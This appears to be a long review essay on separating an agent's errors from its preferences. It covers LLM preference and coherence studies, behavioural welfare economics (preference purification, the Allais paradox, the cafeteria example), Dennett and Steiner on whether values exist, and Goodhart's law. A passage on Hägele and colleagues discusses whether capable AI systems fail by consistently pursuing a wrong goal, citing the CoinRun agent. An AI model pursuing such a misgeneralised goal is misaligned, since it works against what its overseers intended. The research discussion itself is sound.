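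A language model that cooperates in a game might care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or misjudge how the other player will respond. Fitting the reward and the planner together makes it possible to count a misjudgment as an error instead of a preference. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently predict play, but a reward and planner fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Prediction across games is better evidence for a lasting reward than a good fit to one set of answers. The result still depends on which biases the planner is allowed to have, since an error left out of that list could be mistaken for a preference.

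### Steady errors and scattered ones

If a language model were steadily pursuing a wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction each time. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. In the paper, "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

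Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. A model whose programs always fail has an average score of 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. If half its programs pass, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25 and the incoherence is 0.5. If 90 per cent pass, the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09 and the incoherence is 0.9.

On a single test scored this way, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a good model can look incoherent just because its few failures are occasional slips. But this can't easily explain the paper's main finding. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning, even though they answered fewer of them correctly. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, despite being about as accurate.

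The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

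Hägele and colleagues predict that capable systems will fail erratically more often than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. But the measure doesn't detect goals directly. A model that always gives the same wrong half-life has high bias but isn't pursuing a goal, and a clumsy agent with a fixed goal could fail differently each time. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. If it had, they would worry that bias would dominate, so the results are weak evidence about cases like the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin.

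### Motives supplied by a prompt

Prompts can change what a language model appears to want in fairly predictable ways. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. Someone bakes a cake that deserves one star and asks how it was. The speaker chooses among phrases such as "terrible" and "not amazing", and each phrase has a total utility

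U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × image.

The last term measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Ignoring that term, suppose "terrible" scores 1 for information and 0 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the speaker gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2, "terrible" wins by 0.8 to 0.62. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" wins by 0.66 to 0.4. Another number measures how reliably the speaker picks the phrase with the higher total, and this way of choosing is a simple kind of planner.

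Murthy and colleagues fitted these weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Telling the models to be informative or to make someone feel good changed the weights in the expected direction, but by more than the same goals did in people. This is some evidence that the planner and the reward are separable, with the prompt supplying the reward. But the researchers estimated the new weights from the new answers, so they confirmed the direction of the change but did not predict its size.

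Training also changed the weights. When Murthy and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on human or synthetic feedback, the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method.

Starace and Soule examined how much an observer could learn from actions alone. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of 36 profiles, each combining one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "Lawful Good" or "Chaotic Evil". The model played through grid worlds full of encounters with other characters. The researchers trained classifiers on episodes with known profiles and tested them on new episodes.

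The classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The best classifier identified the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, where random guessing among the nine outlooks would give 11 per cent. An agent that wants wealth keeps collecting things, but one that helps a stranger could be kind, expecting a favour in return or building an alliance.

The network's training also affected how it played its characters. In one episode, a warden offered a Chaotic Evil agent power over helpless prisoners. The agent reported him to the authorities, explaining that the prisoners' sobs might signal something urgent. Starace and Soule suggest that the model's safety training kept it from acting out the cruelty in its profile.

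Identifying a motivation that someone assigned to a model doesn't show that the model has one when none is assigned. The researchers chose the four motivations, wrote them into the prompts and trained classifiers on labelled examples of each. Those classifiers would assign one of the four to any agent, even one that moved at random. The training examples also showed which motivations were possible and how this particular network behaved under each, which an observer of an unprompted model wouldn't know. Even so, the classifiers did worse on behaviour from other language models playing the same profiles.

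### Utilities inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's activations as it processed a description of that outcome. The probes worked better in larger models, where they came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the models' choices.

The probe results show that larger networks contain information about how they will rank an outcome, but not that the networks use this information to choose. The results also don't isolate a goal, because a network that had only learned which outcomes people tend to like would give similar results. In the maze network, by contrast, researchers changed the cheese channels and observed the effect on its moves.

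Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by retraining it. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, had it vote on thousands of pairs of outcomes, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answers. They report that the change carried over to new scenarios. However, the training targeted the model's answers and could change the whole network except its final layer, so it doesn't show that the model has a separate store of utilities.

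A stronger test would change a model's internal representation of how good one outcome is without changing the rest of the network. If the model has a separable reward, raising that value should make it work harder for the outcome when nobody has asked about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition would be a demanding setting for this test, because the utilities that predict the models' choices well have no reliable effect on their work there.

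## Can a person's mistakes be told apart from their preferences?

Anyone who acts on a person's behalf has to rely on what that person chooses and says, because nobody can change a single value inside a person's head to see what happens. For a long time economists used a rule called revealed preference, under which someone who could have had salad but took chocolate prefers chocolate and is better off getting it. The rule works only if choices fit one stable ranking. When experiments on bets and prices showed that they often don't, economists faced much the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer.

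Behavioural economists usually treat departures from rational choice as errors. They work out what a person would have chosen without the errors, and judge the person's welfare by those preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call it preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

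### Removing the errors

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the approach in their book *Nudge*. They argue that people make many decisions they would not have made with full attention, all the facts, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whichever food is most prominent. Any arrangement of the food influences them, so the manager may as well put the food that is best for them in the most prominent place.

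Thaler and Sunstein want the customers to be better off "as judged by themselves", so it matters that the errors really are errors. A parent who limits a toddler's chocolate overrides something the child wants. But if a customer takes the cake by mistake, a manager who moves the fruit forward is only helping them get what they wanted anyway.

Other economists have turned purification into a calculation. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

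A well-known contradiction of this kind, the Allais paradox, involves money. Many people would take $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they would also take a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $500,000 be 1, and the utility of $2.5 million be x. The first choice implies

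1 > 0.89 + 0.1x,

so 0.1x is less than 0.11. The second choice implies that 0.1x is greater than 0.11.

Bleichrodt and colleagues would fit these choices with a model in which people weight probabilities unevenly, so that a rise from 99 to 100 per cent matters more than a rise from 10 to 11. The model also allows losses to count for more than gains. They would then replace the uneven weights with the true probabilities, remove the extra weight on losses, and have the doctor use the remaining utilities to choose.

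### A rational agent inside a shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences. Flaws in the shell leave it with poor information, mistaken calculations and decisions that aren't carried out. Economists don't believe people are literally built this way, but Infante and colleagues think the method makes sense only if people have a hidden capacity to form preferences as the inner agent would.

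Their argument starts from the requirement that purified preferences not depend on context. The cafeteria manager needs a target because her customers' choices depend on the display. If the choices they would make without error also depended on the display, purification would give her no target.

Something must therefore produce preferences that don't depend on context. Economists who purify preferences describe in detail how the shell distorts choices, but not how the inner agent forms its preferences. They treat rational choice as what remains after removing the psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already objected to this in 1996, arguing that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

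The inner agent might be the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, with fast, automatic thinking as the shell. But reflective thinking evolved later and seems to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

There is also little sign of the errors that purification is supposed to remove. People who make the Allais choices behave as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but this only describes how they choose. If you told someone that an outcome had a 1 per cent probability and then asked how probable it was, they would presumably say 1 per cent.

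### What a perfect reasoner would choose

Infante and colleagues test purification on Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cream cake or fruit, depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all the available information, flawless reasoning and perfect self-control, but is otherwise like Joe, including in his feelings. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should show what Joe really prefers.

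SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and no amount of computing power can settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. If his reasons leave the choice open, he would still feel Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he could act on it without reasoning badly. His choice could then depend on the display just as Joe's does, so removing every error would leave no determinate preference between cake and fruit.

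If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by deciding always to take the fruit. But he would be making up a preference that Joe never had, and he could just as rationally have made up the opposite one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used the threat of losing money to persuade their students, but a person can avoid that loss without having a complete ranking of the options. Someone who never swaps what they have for anything else can't be led through a series of losing trades. What they end up with depends on what they started with, so no single ranking explains their choices.

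The argument assumes that Joe's reasons leave the choice open. Infante and colleagues say they know of no argument that reasons always settle such choices. That is enough to show that purification can't assume an answer exists, but not that most choices are like Joe's. If Joe had severe diabetes, for example, his reasons might well settle the choice.

### Where the planner and the reward come in

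The shell resembles the planner, and the purified preferences resemble the reward. In these terms, an economist fits a planner p and a reward function R to a person's choices, replaces p with a perfectly rational planner p*, and recommends the choices p*(R) would make.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem implies that Joe's choices fit many pairs of planner and reward. He might want fruit and be distracted by cake at the front, want cake and be distracted by fruit at the front, or want whatever is at the front. An economist trying to purify Joe's preferences of error would recommend fruit in the first case, cake in the second and whichever item is at the front in the third. The economist has to make a normative assumption about which influences on Joe are errors to choose among these explanations.

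The comparison is inexact because the shell, unlike a planner, contains only the distortions. The ability to reason belongs to the inner agent, so removing the shell leaves a reward and a rational planner. Infante and colleagues can therefore ask for a psychological account of the inner agent, while Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs require no such account of the planner.

Also, a reward function gives a number to everything, so it must rank cake and fruit, even if only as a tie. Joe's preferences may have a gap there, which is different from a tie. If he valued the two equally, he would always choose the cake if it were made slightly better, but if he hadn't ranked them at all, he might still take the fruit when it was at the front. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has too many reward functions to choose from, and in Joe's case perhaps none of them describes his preferences.

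### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replies to Infante and colleagues. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for an imaginary species of perfect choosers.) He questions their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for them. He also distances himself from the economists they criticize by treating preferences as evidence about what is good for a person and denying that a person's welfare consists in satisfying them.

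In Hausman's version of the cafeteria, Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer the fruit if he made no mistake. They are ordinary facts about Joe that can be explained without an inner agent.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) add to the story in *‘On the Econ within’*, a rejoinder to Hausman's reply of the same name. Joe also thinks that life's small pleasures matter, and that there is a time for spontaneity as well as for sticking to resolutions. At the counter, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides it is worth it. At home, looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the decision. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

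Hausman can conclude that Joe prefers fruit only by assuming that Joe is right when he is at the mirror and mistaken when he is at the counter. We could ask Joe which judgment better represents his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

Joe's regret at the mirror is still evidence that eating the cake was a mistake, though it is not enough on its own. The evidence would be stronger if he also regretted the cake while hungry and standing at the counter, because it would then be hard to argue that he had simply weighed his preferences differently there.

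Hausman also suggested finding out what people prefer in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that in preference reversals, neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

Another proposal relies on a person's plans. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) defends "values-based preferences", which it connects with resolute choice, or following one's plans. It applies them to Joe's case but accepts that they don't cover every choice. A firm plan to eat fruit would count against choosing the cake. But the Joe in the rejoinder believes in making exceptions, so he would still have to decide whether to make one here.

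### Consistency without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck argues that purification doesn't require an inner agent. On his reading, Infante and colleagues assume that a preference is rational only if the right kind of reasoning produced it. But philosophers also call attitudes rational if they fit together, however they came about. Someone can become more rational in this sense because a friend points out a contradiction.

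Beck therefore defines a person's purified preferences as the preferences they would have if their attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual attitudes. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing the fruit, and believes the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. These attitudes are inconsistent, and changing the last one would make them consistent.

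However, giving up his intention to stay healthy would also make Joe consistent with only one change. Beck accepts that several consistent versions of a person can be equally close to the actual person. Like Hausman, he treats preferences as evidence about welfare, so he can use other evidence to choose between them. People generally do better when they are healthy, which favours the version of Joe who takes the fruit. But if Joe's attitudes were already consistent and he still preferred cake, Beck would usually give that preference more weight than the general fact about health.

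This answers the psychological objection well. Consistency is a relation between attitudes, so Beck doesn't need a mechanism that produces purified preferences, and those preferences needn't be a reward stored anywhere in the person. But the tiebreaker comes from outside Joe's attitudes, so Beck has to make a normative assumption to conclude from consistency that Joe's purified preference is for fruit. And if Joe thinks that one slice won't affect his health, his attitudes are already consistent, whatever he takes.

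Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, agrees that nobody has to assume an inner agent. He argues that well-informed and consistent preferences usually serve people better than other preferences do, and cites experiments in which people wanted to revise circular choices once they noticed them. He is more doubtful about treating preferences as mere evidence of welfare, because it is hard to check whether the evidence is reliable without a theory of what welfare is. In his view, satisfying a person's informed preferences is what makes the person better off.

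### Desires that leave a choice open

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) asks whether purified preferences are supposed to be real or hypothetical. If people actually have them, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement. That may be true of someone who gives in to the temptation to eat cake, but it is implausible for people who make the Allais choices.

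If purified preferences are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. Thoma gives the example of someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if they already knew everything. We can't tell from this whether they want to read today, when they don't know everything.

She responds by looking at the desires from which people form their preferences. Joe has direct desires about features of his options, such as taste, health and cost. He combines them into an overall preference only when he has to choose. That preference can be mistaken by Joe's own standards if it fails to serve his direct desires.

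But direct desires may be too vague to produce a single ranking. Suppose that fruit scores 0.9 for health and 0.4 for taste, while cake scores 0.2 and 0.9. If health has a weight of w and taste a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

fruit: 0.4 + 0.5w

cake: 0.9 − 0.7w.

Fruit scores higher than cake if w is above about 0.42. If Joe's desires only narrow w to between 0.3 and 0.6, neither choice is a mistake. The display may lead him to use one permissible weight on Monday and another on Tuesday. But if the cake is stale and scores only 0.3 for taste, fruit scores higher for every weight in that range.

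Thoma therefore agrees with Infante and colleagues that economists can't generally recover a complete ranking. She defends a more modest method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They first discard choices that clearly rest on a mistake. They then count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Joe never takes stale cake over fruit, so they count fruit as better for him. He sometimes takes fresh cake and sometimes fruit, so they don't rank those two.

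### Assumptions that conflict

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists should state which values they use to infer welfare from choices. Two of the values they discuss seem harmless. One is that context doesn't change what is better for a person. The other is that the person's choice in each context shows what is better for them there.

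The two values conflict in Joe's case. By the second value, cake is better for him when cake is at the front, and fruit is better when fruit is there. The first value rules this out. Economists who purify preferences give up the second value, while Sugden gives up the first and measures people's opportunities instead. Bernheim and Rangel keep both, but only for comparisons where a person's choices are consistent.

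An economist also has to decide what counts as context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe a voter who doesn't know that a candidate has artificially boosted his visibility on social media. An economist may think this matters to the vote because it makes the candidate untrustworthy, but the voter, on finding out, might regard it as a normal campaign tactic. An economist who had left the manipulation out of the context would then have attributed to the voter a concern the voter didn't have.

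### A misread label, a snack and a mug

If someone who wants decaffeinated coffee misreads a label and picks up a jar of ordinary coffee, the mistake is easy to separate from the preference, and both sides of the debate can agree about it. Infante and colleagues accept a similar case, in which customers choose an energy supplier that charges more than its competitors for an identical product.

This case is easy because the shopper has a false belief, which anyone can check against what is in the jar without knowing what the shopper wants. We can also predict that if we correct the belief and leave the shopper's wants alone, the shopper will put the jar back on the shelf. Bernheim's test for a mistake is similar. It requires that the choice rest on a description of the options that conflicts with the available information, and that the person would otherwise have chosen differently.

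The choice alone would also fit a reward for jars that look like decaf at a glance, but a shopper with that reward would keep the jar after rereading the label. Some normative assumptions remain, such as that a choice made with true beliefs is a better guide to what someone wants than one made with false beliefs. Few people would reject this assumption. Thoma points out that overriding people's mistakes about how to reach their goals is still paternalistic, so it may be better to tell the shopper about the mistake than to swap the jars.

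Many real cases are harder to classify. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. If hunger made them overestimate how hungry they would be the next week, they made a factual mistake, and reminding them that they would have had lunch by then should change their choices. If hunger simply made a filling snack seem more worthwhile, they had no false belief to correct.

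With a pure framing effect, there may be nothing to correct. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at various prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same amounts of money. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and the sellers were thinking about losing a mug.

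Neither group had false beliefs about mugs or money. One could say that the sellers overvalued the mug by a factor of about 2.3, or that the choosers undervalued it by more than half. The choosers weren't neutral, even though they didn't own anything yet, because comparing both options with having neither is also a frame.

If the two medians were one person's answers, the method of Bleichrodt and colleagues would presumably value the mug at about $3.12, because it removes the extra weight on losses. It gives a definite answer only because it assumes from the start that this extra weight is an error. Beck's method could remove the conflict by lowering one value or raising the other, and general knowledge about human welfare doesn't show which change is right for the price of a mug.

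Bernheim and Rangel's method gives a partial answer. In both frames, the person prefers the mug to $3 and prefers $8 to the mug, so a helper can act on those comparisons. At $5, the person would keep a mug they owned but wouldn't choose a mug over the money, so the method doesn't rank the two. Fumagalli likewise thinks economists can often find upper and lower limits on what something is worth to a person, even when they can't find a single value.

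A doctor or an adviser may need a single number anyway. Infante and colleagues don't object to choosing one. They compare it to economists mapping unemployment, who have to assign a person with two homes to one address. That choice makes the map usable but doesn't show where the person really lives.

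## Without a true split, do people still have values to be found?

Someone might refuse to sell a mug they own for $5, but not choose the same mug over $5 if they didn't own it. They may have a true value for the mug that is difficult to measure, or any single figure may be an economist's invention. The facts are clearer when an economist lists a person with two homes at one address, because the economist knows where the person really lives.

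The same doubt arises about values in general, meaning whatever a person wants or cares about, whether or not it takes the form of a reward function. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* notes that researchers who try to align AI with human values often don't specify what they mean by "values".

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) contrasts two views of belief that also apply to values. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, which is a fact about a person's insides that others can only guess at. On the other, it is like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends partly on the questioner's interests. A third view is that nobody has beliefs or values at all.

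### Values as facts inside a person

Realists think a person has values whether or not anyone can work out what they are. They don't see Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as an objection, because it concerns only what an observer can learn from behaviour. The two navigation programs, for example, produce identical routes, but anyone who reads their code can tell them apart.

The best argument for realism is that people predict each other very well by asking what the other person wants. We can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, even though it would be hopeless to work this out from the light entering their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained this success by proposing that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain. On his view, these structures form a clean pattern, which behaviour matches only roughly because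 of slips and distractions.

The rats that stopped pressing a lever for spoiled food are some evidence for this view. But a regular pattern in behaviour doesn't require a stored copy of the pattern. Dennett points out that a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics although the bird has no record of them. Similarly, a person might behave honestly because of hundreds of separate habits, none of which is a general desire to be honest.

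### Values as patterns

Interpretivists think that attributing values to someone is a way of modelling them. Some models are better than others, but there may be no single true one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends this position mainly for beliefs and treats desires the same way.

Dennett begins with a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, a short rule describes the whole picture. If nine dots break the rule, listing their positions adds about ten bits each, or about 90 bits in total. Someone who doesn't care about individual dots can shorten the description further by treating these exceptions as noise. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

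Two people can find different patterns in the same dots. Jones might use a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they bet on the next dot and allow for their error rates, both can make money. Dennett takes this as evidence that both patterns are real. He observes that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see, though people have by selling them.

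Brown and Jones then try to predict what a woman called Ella will do. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but they sometimes make different predictions about what she will order for dinner, or even whether she will take her own life. When they disagree, each is right some of the time and attributes the wrong predictions to noise. Dennett argues that if neither can use the results to improve their account, no deeper fact makes one account the true description of what Ella believes and wants.

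A footnote in the essay gives an example even more like the problem of splitting a planner from a reward. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

Interpretations can still be clearly wrong. If defending an account of Ella requires claiming that she mistook bullets for chocolates in foil, and then inventing a story about why, we should reject it. But requiring an interpretation to be brief and accurate doesn't exclude the negated pair of planner and reward. Dennett's version of interpretivism excludes that pair by assuming from the start that people are rational and want what they ought to want, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's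 sense.

### Nothing to find

Eliminativists think beliefs and desires don't exist. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects scientists to stop talking about them once neuroscience finds a far better way of describing what people do. Dennett replies that a more accurate description could be too cumbersome to use. Nobody yet knows whether neuroscience will develop as Churchland expects.

The psychologist Nick Chater's argument relies less on future discoveries. Jason Collins, in *Nick Chater’s The Mind is Flat*, quotes Chater's claim that nobody has ever been "guided by inner beliefs or desires". In Blackmore and Troscianko's (2019) summary of Chater's book, people find it hard to explore the depths of their minds because there are no depths. Chater proposes that the brain improvises each thought and action while trying to keep it consistent with earlier ones. He compares this to a judge who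 decides each new case by reinterpreting old ones.

This account fits much of the evidence from choice experiments, such as the orderly prices that students based on arbitrary digits and the fluent reasons people gave for choosing a face they had rejected. Dennett himself thinks that language makes desires look more definite than they are. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer had no number in mind and would have to invent one to answer.

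But when a judge follows precedent, someone who has read the old cases can often predict the next decision. An interpretivist would say that this pattern is what we mean by the judge's values. Chater's account is therefore a better argument against a stored ranking than against values of every kind. It also seems less plausible for basic needs. When their bodies lacked salt, the rats went straight to a salty spray they had never liked before, so they were not trying to stay consistent with an earlier liking.

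### The choices a modeller has to make

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about machines that learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues in more detail against a single set of true values. He points out that people are physical systems with no utility function written inside their skulls. To get values out of such a system, an observer has to make several choices.

The observer must decide what counts as the person. For example, one could say that a reluctant addict wants heroin, or that the addict doesn't want it and the craving is a kind of interference. People who disagree about this could still agree about everything the addict says and does, and about every event in the addict's brain.

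The observer also has to choose a way of describing the person's world. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of brief sensations. An observer who considered only sensations might advise him to give up dancing, stay at home and eat sugar all day.

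People also contradict themselves, as Joe did when he approved of the cake at the counter and regretted it in front of the mirror. An observer needs one rule for settling such conflicts and another for extending the person's preferences to new situations. Steiner argues that different rules can lead to very different values, and that nothing in the person makes one set of rules correct.

One natural rule is to pick the model that predicts best. In Steiner's version, a model's score is the number of bits it saves in predicting someone minus the number needed to state it. Suppose one model of a person saves 1,000 bits and takes 200 to state, while a more detailed model saves 1,100 and takes 300. Both score 800, but they may attribute different wants to the person.

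The rule must also limit which models the observer can use. Otherwise, the observer could model the person as a collection of atoms and conclude that what the person wants is to obey the laws of physics. Steiner therefore considers only models that treat the person as an agent with human limitations, but he admits he can't specify exactly which models those are. He compares the preferences in such models to the ideal gas law, which is useful under ordinary conditions but isn't fundamental. We know many such regularities about people but have no complete theory from which they all follow.

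People can help by explaining how they want others to interpret them. An addict might insist that the craving is not a real preference. Steiner calls these preferences about interpretation meta-preferences, and thinks a machine should learn and respect them. But the machine has to infer them from the same words and actions as everything else, and they too can conflict. What it learns may also depend on its starting assumptions. Steiner accepts this circularity because he thinks any observer has to start with some assumptions.

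### Goodhart's law without a true target

Steiner's argument changes the meaning of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people try hard to score well on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. In Steiner's example, a 100-question test is a good guide to how much students know until schools start teaching only those 100 answers.

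The usual version of Goodhart's law compares a measure, U, with what people truly want, V. When U is pushed very high, it tends to stop tracking V. The highest scores may be partly luck, extreme cases may be unusual in other ways that matter, and some actions raise U without raising V. The law therefore seems to imply that a machine will fail if its learned values differ even slightly from human values. Steiner thinks this conclusion is misleading because people have no V.

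Steiner replaces U with one model of a person's values, and V with other reasonable models, especially the ones that come to mind when people talk about what they want. In this version, a world that is extremely good according to one model is often bad according to others. He calls the usual version "absolute" and his own "relative". An advantage of the relative version is that an observer can build several models and compare them, which is impossible with a hidden V.

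The two versions agree about the school, because every reasonable model of the teachers says that they wanted educated students. They can disagree when the models do. Steiner imagines someone with ten models of their own taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. Suppose that all ten rate an ordinary meal at 8. If exactly one model is true and each is equally likely to be the true one, the strange meal has an expected rating of

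(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

and the person should order it. Steiner doesn't think that any of the models is the true one, so he sees no need to take an average. He would give more weight to the pessimistic models and order the ordinary meal. In his view, there is no hidden paradise in the strange situations where models of our preferences fall apart, because in those situations the notion of a preference has itself broken down.

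A realist could also avoid the strange meal by doubting any model that gives a rating of 1,000 out of 10. Both calculations assume that the ten models use the same scale, but Steiner says that comparing preferences across models is still an open problem. Observers may therefore find it harder to compare their models than he suggests.

### Are values missing or only hard to find?

A reader of the series objected that Steiner's points show only that values are hard to infer, and that one model could still be right. In the same way, two doctors can disagree about how to test for a virus even though there is a fact about whether the patient has it.

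The objection is correct that one can't prove something is absent by listing ways to miss it. But the doctors know what would make one of them right: virus particles in the patient's blood. Realists need to name something similar for values. In the series' last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner challenges anyone looking for true values to explain how their method models people and why it is better than the reasonable alternatives. For the first navigation program, one could answer by pointing to the table of costs, but nobody has given such an answer for everything a person cares about.

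The same reader defended the usual version of Goodhart's law as an impossibility argument, which may assume that true values exist for the sake of argument. If a machine would go wrong even with a true target, having no target can hardly make its task easier. This is a reasonable defence of the law as a warning. But if the true values V don't exist, a machine can't fall short of them, so the conclusion doesn't automatically follow without the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound has the same limitation.

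Another reader used this point against Steiner, arguing that if there were no fact about what people want overall, there would be no fact about whether a machine served them well. The relative version of Goodhart's law partly answers this argument. A machine can do badly according to every reasonable model of what people want, and people can object to that without knowing which model is true, or whether any is.

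Letting preferences vary with the environment might also help. A person could prefer apples in the world of their ancestors and Doritos in the modern one, and also have preferences about which world to live in. Steiner replies that people don't act like consistent maximisers even within a single environment, so building one large set of values from many local ones doesn't help.

A more promising reply is that the theorem uses only behaviour, and we know much more about people than what they do. We can study their brains, and we know that natural selection shaped them. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using this kind of knowledge to say what human values are. Steiner answers that we can infer what people want from evolution only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want. Evolution can help an observer extend an interpretation of one creature to others,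 but it can't supply the first interpretation.

Natural selection favoured people who had children, but many people use contraception and choose not to have any. An observer could conclude that they want children and are making a mistake, or that they want sex and affection, which used to lead to children. The history of the species fits both conclusions, and brain recordings need interpreting too.

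Such evidence can still rule out many models. If researchers found that changing one signal in the brain altered a person's plans as changing a stored value would, models without that value would seem much less plausible. Steiner's reply shows that evidence always needs interpretation, but not that several equally good interpretations will remain once we have all the evidence.

### A daughter and her double

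Ruth spends two hours every Sunday with her mother, who has dementia and is frightened of everyone else. Anna and Ben have each built a model of Ruth. Anna thinks Ruth wants her mother to have company, while Ben thinks Ruth wants to be with her mother.

Let c be the hours of company that Ruth's mother has in a week, and v the hours that Ruth spends with her. Anna values a week at 3c and Ben values it at 3v, and both subtract the same amount for the journey. Because the mother has company only when Ruth is there, c and v are always equal. The two models therefore give the same score to everything Ruth could do in an ordinary week. They both predict that she will visit on Sundays, stay at home when she is ill and stay longer on her mother's birthday. So does any mixture of the two,

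ac + (3 − a)v,

where a can be anything from 0 to 3.

An agency then offers Ruth an actor who looks and sounds so much like her that her mother won't notice the difference. The actor would sit with her mother for ten hours a week, but Ruth would have to stop visiting, because seeing two daughters would upset her mother.

| | Anna's model | Ben's model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth keeps visiting (c = 2, v = 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
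| Ruth accepts the actor (c = 10, v = 0) | 30 | 0 | 10a |

If we ignore the journey, Ruth should accept the offer when a is above 0.6 and refuse it when a is below 0.6. Her actions so far give no information about a. The offer is also an example of Steiner's version of Goodhart's law, because the plan that multiplies Anna's score by five reduces Ben's to zero.

If Ruth refuses, Ben will say that she acted on what she wants. Anna could accept that she herself was wrong, or she could say that Ruth wants the best for her mother but refused out of squeamishness. So they may still disagree after Ruth answers, this time about whether her refusal was a mistake.

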